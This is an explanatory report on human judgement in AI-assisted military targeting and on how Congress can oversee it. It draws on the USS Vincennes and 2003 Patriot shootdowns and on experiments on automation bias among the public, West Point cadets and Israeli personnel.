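# Human judgement in AI-enabled military decisions and how Congress can oversee it

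## What human judgement means in military decisions, and what Congress can do about it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance imagery, propose targets, match weapons to those targets and, in some weapons, carry out the attack. The United States is putting a great deal of money into this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the President asked Congress for $58.5 billion in AI-related investment for fiscal year 2027. The service, which is Congress's own nonpartisan research staff, adds that in its strategy documents the Department of Defense leaves responsibility for decisions with military leaders and authorized personnel. (The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, a secondary name under an executive order.)

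Human judgement here means deciding whether a particular object, at a particular moment, is a lawful target worth attacking, given who else may be hurt. Software can do much of the work that leads up to that decision. The hard questions are how much it can do before the person is only approving its result, and how anyone outside the department, especially Congress, could tell when that has happened.

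### One strike, step by step

In U.S. doctrine, targeting means selecting and prioritizing targets and matching the right response to them (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Joint Publication 3-60*, 2018). For targets that turn up during operations, a U.S. Army manual lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO (2016) adds "exploit" before "assess". Soldiers often call this targeting sequence the kill chain.

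Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher fires on an American base and then drives into a nearby town. The command post expects the launcher to move again within half an hour.

1. Find. Drones and satellites send back more video than the staff can watch. Software sorts it and flags eleven vehicles that look like the launcher.
2. Identify. An analyst compares the flagged vehicles with other intelligence and decides which of them, if any, is the launcher. Software may recommend an answer by ranking the eleven and giving each a score. This is the "fix" step of the military lists, and Italy recorded a reservation to NATO doctrine to make clear that positive identification of such targets belongs there.
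3. Choose a weapon. Software may list the aircraft and missiles within reach, with their arrival times and likely effects, and recommend one.
4. Estimate civilian harm. Software can combine the blast radius with building records and the number of people likely to be nearby at that hour. If the records are old, the estimate can be precise and badly wrong.
5. Approve. A commander weighs the military gain against the expected harm, with advice from a military lawyer, and then orders the strike, delays it or refuses it. Software may put everything from the earlier steps on one screen, with a recommendation.
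6. Strike. A crew may release a weapon that flies to the point a person chose. Or a person may launch a weapon into an area where its own software picks out a vehicle and attacks. Only in the second case does software act in the full sense.
7. Assess. Analysts look at new imagery to learn what the weapon hit and whom it hurt. Software may sort that imagery and recommend a second strike.

Because there is only half an hour to decide, this is what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call dynamic targeting, which handles unscheduled targets, usually within the current 24 hours. Deliberate targeting handles known targets that have been planned for, and leaves more time to check them. Both are part of a six-phase cycle that starts well before anyone sees a truck. In the first phase, the commander sets priorities, the criteria for identifying a target and the actions that subordinates may take.

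A good deal of human judgement comes before the approval. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told members of Congress at a September 2026 hearing, covered by Military Times, that if commanders have decided a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within a limit that people set. If they set that limit badly, the strikes will be bad even if the software makes no error.

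### Software that advises and weapons that act

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets, plans or weapons, which a person then accepts or rejects. In the imagined strike, everything up to the approval is decision support. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The person who launches one still makes a judgement, but about an area, a period and a class of target, because they may never see the vehicle the weapon hits.

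Two more terms describe the person's role. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing because he is distracted, unsure or out of contact, the weapon fires only in the second case.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reviews the scholarship on human oversight and concludes that having a person formally in the loop means little unless that person can understand what the system is doing, follow it as it happens, intervene, and answer for the outcome. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, likewise told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported.

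A hypothetical case shows how an officer can approve strikes without exercising much judgement. The officer receives 120 proposed strikes in a twelve-hour shift, an average of six minutes for each. The screen shows a location, a label ("rocket launcher"), a score and an estimate of civilian harm, but the original video is in another system. The officer can approve a proposal with one button press but must write a paragraph of reasons to reject it. By the end of the shift, the log contains 120 human approvals, so every strike counts as having had a human in the loop.

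Suppose that six of the 120 proposals were wrong. An officer who approves everything allows the same strikes the software would have made alone. An officer who rejects six at random will catch, on average, 0.3 of the wrong ones, so a record of refusals proves little. The officer improves on the software only if he is more likely to refuse wrong proposals than correct ones, which requires information the software lacked or misread. A committee cannot tell whether he is doing this from the statement that "a person approves every strike".

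### What judgement needs

The September hearing opened with a case from 2004, which Military Times retells. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader on patrol in Kirkuk, Iraq, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. They were a target by any simple list of criteria. But Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were brothers of a bridegroom and were shooting in celebration.

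Ellison could see a face, which gave him more information than the category "armed men firing." A person who approves strikes from a screen needs comparable information, such as the original imagery, its date, the reports that contradict the label, and an honest statement of what information the software lacks. An officer who sees only a score has no way to check it.

He also had time, though only seconds. How much time is enough depends on the decision. Seconds may be enough to judge a face across a street, but they are far too few to find out that a building's use has changed. Mysyshyn said that AI in Ukraine has shortened some decisions from hours to minutes, and she doubted that one person supervising several systems could recognize a wrong recommendation fast enough to prevent the harm.

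The third condition is competence, which means understanding the machine as well as the battlefield. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that statistical AI can fail differently from ordinary software because a small change in the input can produce a very different output. An officer who has only seen the system succeed has no sense of when it is likely to fail. Chapa asked for special training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems.

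Human judgement also requires the authority to refuse, and people must be able to use that authority without being punished for it. Ellison could order his squad to hold fire, and the squad obeyed. An officer may have the same authority on paper but know that superiors count strikes per day, or that only refusals have to be justified.

The last condition, responsibility afterwards, supports the other four. If investigators can establish what the officer saw, how long he had and why he approved, then he and his commanders have a reason to take care, and the department can learn from the error. Investigators need records to do this. Chapa warned that it can be difficult to reconstruct how complex systems produced a particular recommendation. Without that reconstruction, responsibility tends to fall on whoever approved the recommendation, even if that person could not have known better.

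Two tendencies can impair judgement even where these conditions hold. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An officer with this bias might see "rocket launcher" on the screen and stop looking. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output even when it is the better guide, as when an officer remembers one bad recommendation and dismisses the next ten good ones. Because these tendencies need opposite corrections, a warning not to trust the software may help the first officer but make the second one worse. A commander should want officers to rely on the machine according to how good it is at the task in hand.

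### The committees and the annual defence law

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees do most of the overseeing. Each has seven subcommittees in the current Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the legislative process. The House has one for cyber, information technologies and innovation, and the Senate has one for emerging threats and capabilities. Military AI crosses subcommittee boundaries, since a targeting program can also be an intelligence matter or part of a missile purchase.

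Their main instrument is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law through which Congress sets defence policy and authorizes spending. Congress had enacted one for 64 consecutive fiscal years through 2025, so members who want a defence provision to become law try to get it into this bill. The process starts with the President's budget request, due in early February. The committees hold hearings with the department's leaders, and then each drafts and amends its own bill in sessions called markups. The Senate committee generally does this behind closed doors. Each bill then goes to its chamber's floor, where the Senate may need 60 votes to end debate. Members drawn mainly from the two committees settle the differences, and both chambers vote on the identical text before it goes to the President.

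The bill for fiscal 2027 shows how much can go wrong on the way. The House committee approved its version by 44 to 12 on 4 June 2026 and the Senate committee followed by 18 to 9 on 12 June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. On 14 July a Senate vote to begin debate failed, 50 to 46, as Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the level of spending, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* recounts. The House passed its bill on 22 July, nearly on party lines. (The published tallies differ: MeriTalk has 219 to 206, and Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, has 216 to 212.)

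Staff began merging the two bills in September although the Senate had not passed its version, and the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees handled the final bargaining (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Congress took a similar shortcut with the fiscal 2025 act, which it passed as an amendment to an unrelated bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a package that might combine the NDAA, which was not yet law, with government funding. A few people thus do much of the decisive drafting in private, where they can drop a provision on AI without a vote.

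### What Congress can use

Law is Congress's strongest tool. Congress can pass a law that forbids a use of AI, sets conditions on it or requires a test before the department fields a system.

The NDAA authorizes spending, but the money comes from separate bills written by the appropriations committees. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion. Congress can refuse money for a program, or withhold part of it until the department meets a condition. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) highlights a small but pointed example: limits on officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

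Hearings put officials on the record, in public or in closed session. Their value depends on members' follow-up questions, and a member who does not know that the original video is stored in another system will not ask about it.

Congress can make the department collect and hand over information by requiring a report. The NDAA for fiscal 2022, for example, required the department to review its applications of AI and set performance measures, according to the Congressional Research Service. But officials answer only what Congress asks in the statute. The department must report each year on civilian casualties, but it is not specifically required to say whether AI contributed to an incident. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that Congress add this requirement.

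Only the Senate confirms senior civilian officials and military officers, and senators can extract answers or promises from them before consenting. The large number of nominees weakens this power. Defense Daily's *Navy Nominations Clear Committee, Top Two Excluded From En Bloc Vote* reported that when the Senate committee approved nominees for the Navy's top posts on 1 December, more than 100 other nominees were set to go through in a single vote.

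When requests fail, committees turn to subpoenas, which are orders to testify or produce documents. In practice, the majority party controls them. If an official defies a subpoena, the chamber can sue or vote to refer the official for prosecution. After a referral, the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, decides whether to prosecute. The President may also claim executive privilege, which protects the confidentiality of White House deliberations. The privilege has limits, but courts can take a long time to decide where they lie.

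The White House was preparing for such fights in November 2026, after elections that gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an executive order that requires federal contractors to consult the administration about congressional inquiries and to withhold communications it considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. The White House counsel had already told agencies to seek approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. The order on contractors may matter more for military AI, because private suppliers build many of the systems and often know best how they work.

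### Law, report language and directives

A rule about human judgement can take several forms that look alike in writing. For example, a rule might require an officer to see the original imagery, with its date, before approving a strike.

If Congress puts the rule in the text of the NDAA and the President signs the bill, the rule is binding law. The Secretary of Defense cannot set it aside unless the text allows a waiver, and it lasts until it expires or Congress changes it.

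A committee can instead put the rule in the report that accompanies its bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on how to read the NDAA explains that committees use such directive report language to tell an official to do something by a set date. It is not legally binding, but officials generally treat it as a mandate and comply, and they have good reason to, since the same committee will write next year's bill. Report language is easier to obtain than law because the full chamber neither debates nor amends it, and the committee can put sensitive matters in a classified annex. It works well for demanding a briefing but is poorly suited to setting a lasting limit on the use of force, because a secretary who ignores it breaks no law.

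A department directive is an order from the department's leaders to their own organization. Service members and officials have to follow it, and it can be far more detailed than a statute. But those leaders can also rewrite it, grant exceptions or cancel it without a vote in Congress. The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force comes from Directive 3000.09, and several bills in 2026 would move parts of that directive into law.

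## Two air-defence failures: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

Air-defence crews have used automated targeting for decades because an incoming missile leaves too little time to do everything by hand. Their software was simpler than today's AI, but they had a similar role, since someone had to decide what a contact the machine presented was and whether to shoot. American crews got this wrong in 1988 and again in 2003, and later inquiries compared what the machines showed with what the crews did.

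### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded its own data, so investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the recordings with the crew's testimony. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains their findings and the comments of the senior officers who reviewed them.

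The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter, and by 06:43 Greenwich time the Vincennes was fighting them. When one of its guns jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots so that the other could fire, and books and loose equipment fell around the crew in the combat information center.

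To identify an aircraft, the crew relied partly on its transponder, which answers a radio query with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes. Civilian aircraft use Mode III codes, which military aircraft can also use.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away after take-off, Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
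| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule; the flight is 27 minutes late |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14s; the label becomes "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
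| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire; some operators later remember a descent beginning |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain, who decides to fire at about the end of this minute |
| 06:54 | 10 miles and 12,950 feet at launch; 8 miles and 13,500 feet at impact | Several of the crew remember about 7,800 feet |

The Mode II report was probably a real signal from a different aircraft. Aegis's record of the airliner contains no Mode II reply. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but his query device did not follow it and stayed set on Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, and the investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered.

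The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own console showed its altitude. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment": once he was sure that an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously fitted the data to that belief. The investigators also allowed for a simpler explanation, that he read out the falling range and others heard it as altitude. Meanwhile, other operators on the ship were broadcasting warnings that gave the correct altitude, which rose from 4,000 feet to 7,000 and then 10,000.

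Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and turned the key himself. He was directing the gunboat battle, had set his display to it, and relied on his air-warfare adviser for information about aircraft. The adviser had a readout in front of him that would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he did not check the reports against it. The large screens that the senior officers shared could not show altitude. One officer stood up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Investigators estimated that Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

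The Department of Defense investigation does not support the claim, made in some later accounts, that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew ignored it. Aegis recorded a Mode III code, a steady climb, and a position inside a commercial air corridor, about three miles from its centre line. These data were sound and contradicted two of the crew's beliefs. They fitted an airliner but did not rule out a military aircraft, since Iranian military aircraft had used every transponder mode and sometimes followed airline routes. Operators assigned the labels on the display, "unknown-assumed enemy" and then "F-14". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. "That decision is still a matter for human judgment," he wrote.

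The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information in Aegis. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and sent the adviser a letter of censure. Crowe doubted that the descent report was decisive. In his view, an aircraft without the F-14 label would still have been an unidentified contact from a military airfield, closing at five or six miles a minute and not answering warnings. He recommended dropping the censure, and the Secretary of Defense agreed.

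Crowe was right that Rogers had very little time. But the silence he counted against the aircraft was weak evidence. The investigators thought the airline pilot was probably too busy during the climb to listen to the emergency frequency, and found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot is the Army's main ground-based system against aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot had probably stopped all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. American Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft. John Hawley, who studied the Patriot crews for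 the Army Research Laboratory, counted these as two of the units' eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting systems to the people who use them.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, with a crew of two. The Royal Air Force's inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes, makes it possible to follow the error through the system:

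1. The Tornado began its descent. Patriot's computer compared its flight path with the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were broad, because they covered the many types in the world and not just the known threat from Iraq, and the Tornado met them.
2. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. The transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the cockpit did not display.
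3. A symbol on the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
4. The crew fired, and both airmen died.

The inquiry says that the battery was operating autonomously, meaning apart from its battalion headquarters. The crew still made the decision to launch. The battery was separated from headquarters because its communications equipment was on its way from the United States, and its only contact was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

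The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. The Ministry and Hawley may be counting from different moments, though neither says so. The Ministry's figure is better supported because its inquiry had witness statements from both countries and exchanged information with the Army's investigators, while Hawley mentions his only in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles. The difference affects which safeguards are practical, since a minute might be enough for one call to the neighbouring battery, while ten seconds would barely be enough to read the screen.

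The crew was fully trained, but the training itself contributed to the shooting. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognizing threats in general, with little attention to the specific threats from Iraq or to spotting false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the sky. U.S. Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry counted those rules among the causes because they were not strong enough to keep a crew from firing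 on a friendly aircraft.

On 2 April two Patriot missiles struck a U.S. Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Neither Hawley's paper nor the Defense Science Board's public summary says how long the Patriot crew had to act or whether the battery was set to fire unless someone stopped it, and the Board's full report is classified. The case is therefore better evidence about the system's misidentification of aircraft than about what the crew did.

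The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operation as "largely automatic", with operators who had learned to trust the software. It thought this design would make sense under heavy missile attack, when crews would have no time to study each track. In Iraq in 2003, however, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties per missile. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the software mislabelled a friendly aircraft only once in a million observations, two million observations would still produce two false alarms, so software that looked almost perfect in a test could kill friendly crews in a month of war.

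### How the crews came to trust the machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence post at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's team to explain how the branch had reached this point. Vane worried about operators who did not seem to take in what their screens showed and had what he called an "absolute trust in automation".

Hawley traced the problem to the designers. As the Army added functions to Patriot over 25 years, the software took over more of the work and left the operators with whatever it could not handle. Nobody worked out what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or what training they would need. The job had changed from operating a weapon to supervising an automatic one, but the drills and the way the Army picked crews stayed much the same.

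A supervisor has to know when the machine is likely to be wrong. Operational tests before the 2003 war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The developers did not fully correct this, and crew training did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had also strengthened the habit of trusting it. Crews practised fixed routines and took their skill at them as proof that they were ready. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the positions that controlled firing. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because they largely did what the Army had trained them to do.

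### Whether a human approval would have prevented the deaths

In the Tornado case, people accepted a wrong machine classification. The Patriot crews fit the definition of automation bias well, and Hawley uses that term for them. On the Vincennes, the machine data was sound, but the key people listened to colleagues they trusted and did not look at the recorded altitude. The Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because nobody there weighed that altitude and decided to distrust it.

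Both the Vincennes and the Tornado shootdowns had a human approval step, so requiring one would not have prevented them. The Vincennes engagement had two such steps. Before Rogers turned the key, he reported the approaching "F-14" to his task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who agreed to the engagement and told him to warn the aircraft first. But according to the Department of Defense investigation, Less had no usable live data link to the ship, so he could not check the identification he was given.

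It is unclear whether requiring human approval would have prevented the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18. If the battery was set to fire automatically, the requirement would at least have given someone the chance to refuse. But a crew with the same training that saw only a missile symbol might well have approved the launch.

Better information would probably have helped more than requiring another person's approval. The British inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly, even without a working transponder. On the Vincennes, several consoles already showed the correct altitude, and the adviser needed to take a moment to read his own before passing on the report that the aircraft was descending.

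Waiting might have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change and the Ministry of Defence says the system would then probably have reclassified it. On the Vincennes, Rogers let the aircraft come from 20 miles to about 10 before he fired, but the reports he received in that time grew more alarming and nobody checked them. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for evidence that the first identification was wrong.

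The best defence of these crews is that waiting can also be dangerous. If the contact had been an anti-radiation missile, the Patriot crew could have died because they paused, and Crowe made a similar case for Rogers. No approval procedure removes that risk. Commanders can decide beforehand how much of it to accept, and in Iraq in 2003, with thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, they had good reason to tell crews to accept more.

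### What the services changed, and whether it worked

After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the query device follow the selected aircraft. He wanted the air-warfare adviser relieved of radio duties because they had left the adviser less able to judge the contact himself. He also proposed missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, close to simulated attackers. Crowe added that Aegis displays should separate the few vital facts from the rest.

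The task force in the Gulf had already revised its radio warning when Crist reviewed the findings in early August. The other proposals went to the Navy for action. Fogarty had finished his report less than four weeks after the shootdown, so it could not show whether any of the proposals worked. Testing them would have meant putting crews through a similar fight with the old and new displays and counting how often they misidentified an airliner.

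The Royal Air Force's remedies dealt mostly with the aircraft. Its reviewing commander called for a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

For Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over the system's major actions, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army developed a software upgrade to address many of the faults seen in Iraq. It also tried out a larger coordination center at battalion level, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis ship. The battalion center would take over firing decisions from the two people in each battery's control van. The Army then ran an operational test of these changes, under realistic conditions and with the kind of soldiers who would use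 them.

Hawley's team took part as evaluators. The soldiers had completed their training events before the test without reaching the required level of performance. During the test, in conditions that resembled those of 2003, they still engaged friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley has a professional interest in showing that human performance deserves more attention, but the Army's own evaluation center came to a similar view, finding that the new software required more of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

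Because the crews were poorly prepared, the test could not clearly show whether the redesign worked well. A bad result might have been due to the software, the soldiers or both. Hawley also saw planners rewrite parts of the test to work around what the crews could not do, which makes a system look better than it is. He says the Army's request to release the upgrade mostly left out the human problems and described the system as in good order.

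The Army's rules made it easy to leave training faults uncorrected. When a test exposes an equipment fault, the program manager must produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator tracks progress. In this case the evaluator concluded that it had no authority to require such a plan for training. It could tell the commands responsible for training that their crews were not ready, but those commands did not have to reply.

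## Experiments on how people use machine advice, and designs that improve it

The Army's test of its Patriot changes could not separate the effects of software faults from those of the soldiers' poor preparation. In a controlled experiment, researchers can separate such causes because they decide what advice each person gets and know whether it is right. Since 2022 several teams have run such experiments on military decisions. In some, people followed a machine's wrong advice. In others, they ignored the machine's advice or held it to a stricter standard than advice from a human source.

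### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Fairly junior personnel do this kind of work with machine help, and Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to approach it differently from them.

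Participants learned to look at the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

Participants then completed ten timed trials. In one of the easier ones, a participant has ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from a picture in which some of its features are partly covered. She answers "friendly". She then reads that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as an enemy, and that the algorithm "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". After seeing her first answer again, she can keep it or switch for her final answer.

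In other trials the advice comes from a "human analyst", or the screen describes the adviser as still being tested. In about one trial in nine there is no advice, and the participant's first answer is final. The last five trials are harder, with seven seconds to decide and one feature completely hidden.

Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time, whatever participants read on screen about testing. With only two possible answers, that is no better than chance, and participants had no obvious way to discover this. The experiment measures how people react to a claim about an adviser, but it cannot show whether they would learn from experience how good the adviser is.

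People switched in 23 per cent of the trials with advice. Advice that agrees with someone's first answer gives them no reason to switch, and random advice contradicts about half of all first answers. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in nearly half of those trials.

The result that attracted most attention was that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch their answers on its advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored people on their AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. Those with the lowest scores switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with slightly higher scores, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, while people who know more understand its limits.

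Switching is not the same as automation bias, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Among people who had done badly when practising, Horowitz and Kahn found that about half of the switches corrected a mistake for those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most. This result fits their explanation better than the switching rates do.

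Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers in response to AI advice. People who got every practice picture wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with a perfect score.

### The same test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report the results of running the experiment in May 2025 at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains Army officers. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a very small course bonus. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the 2022 sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

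| Percentage of trials | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52 | 77 |
| Switched after advice (descriptive statistics) | 23 | 14 |
| Switched after advice (comparison of conditions) | 11.6 | 6.5 |
| Same basis: adviser extensively tested | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| Same basis: adviser still in testing | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| Same basis: AI advice | 12.1 | 6.5 |
| Same basis: human advice | 11.1 | 6.1 |
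| Followed wrong AI advice, easy trials | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, easy trials | 45.1 | 44.4 |

Kahn and colleagues report two sets of switching rates and do not explain why they differ. The descriptive statistics give 23 and 14 per cent, while the comparison of conditions gives rates about half as high. The cadets' rates of 8.5 and 4.6 per cent come from the comparison of conditions, so they are comparable only with other rates from it. In both sets, the cadets switched a good deal less than the public.

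The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had a good test record as when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. Neither factor affected how the young members of the public responded.

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easy trials with AI advice, where a participant could check the picture against the guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the totals seem to include trials in which the advice was right. (With five easy trials each and AI advice in four trials out of nine, the 236 cadets would have had about 524 easy trials with advice, right or wrong.) When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age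 and practice score, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues take them as evidence that both groups dismiss good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But if about half of the cadets' 516 trials had right advice, 229 rejections would be almost nine in ten of those trials. The cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice, so they must often have had the right answer before the AI agreed with them, leaving them nothing to switch to. The figures are poor evidence of algorithm aversion because the count probably includes many people who kept a correct answer. Kahn and colleagues themselves warn that someone may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

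### Whether training explains the cadets' results

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and made people and machines its academic theme for 2024–25. Defense One (2026) reported on the experiment and wrote that these efforts "seemed to work". Kahn and colleagues lean towards the same conclusion but say they cannot prove it.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, but a person who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has a reason to refuse it. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained. That counts only partly against this explanation, because five untimed pictures are a crude measure of how well someone can identify aircraft in ten seconds.

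The cadets also chose to take part, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey, so the ones who did may have been more careful than the rest. West Point had selected them for ability before teaching them anything, and they differed from the comparison group in other ways. For example, 59 per cent had a technical or scientific education, against 36 per cent of the public.

Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues rightly point out that the task had not changed. Their other argument, that the average person still knows little about AI, is less convincing because chatbots spread widely between 2022 and 2025, and many young people will have seen one give a confident wrong answer. Testing a group of civilian students in 2025 would have easily addressed this problem.

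The same paper provides the strongest evidence against AI teaching as the cause. Once its statistical model accounted for which group a person belonged to, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it made a detectable difference to whether people followed wrong advice. If knowing about AI protected people, those with higher AI scores should have followed wrong advice less. Something else about the cadets made the difference, possibly their military training in making decisions, their skill at the task, the way West Point selects students, or how seriously they took the survey.

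Random assignment could separate these. West Point could give a randomly chosen half of an incoming class the AI course in the autumn and the other half in the spring, and test everyone in between. Until someone does this, a committee told that training has solved automation bias should ask what the untrained comparison group was.

### Soldiers who discount the machine

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, describes two other experiments, with tasks closer to the use of force. In them, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real targeting decision-support system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers and a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers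 than when it came from the system. The gap was widest where the expected civilian harm was high. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

The researchers call the result algorithm aversion, which is fair if the system was at least as reliable as the officers. If its reliability was unknown, it seems sensible to want more evidence before killing civilians on its advice.

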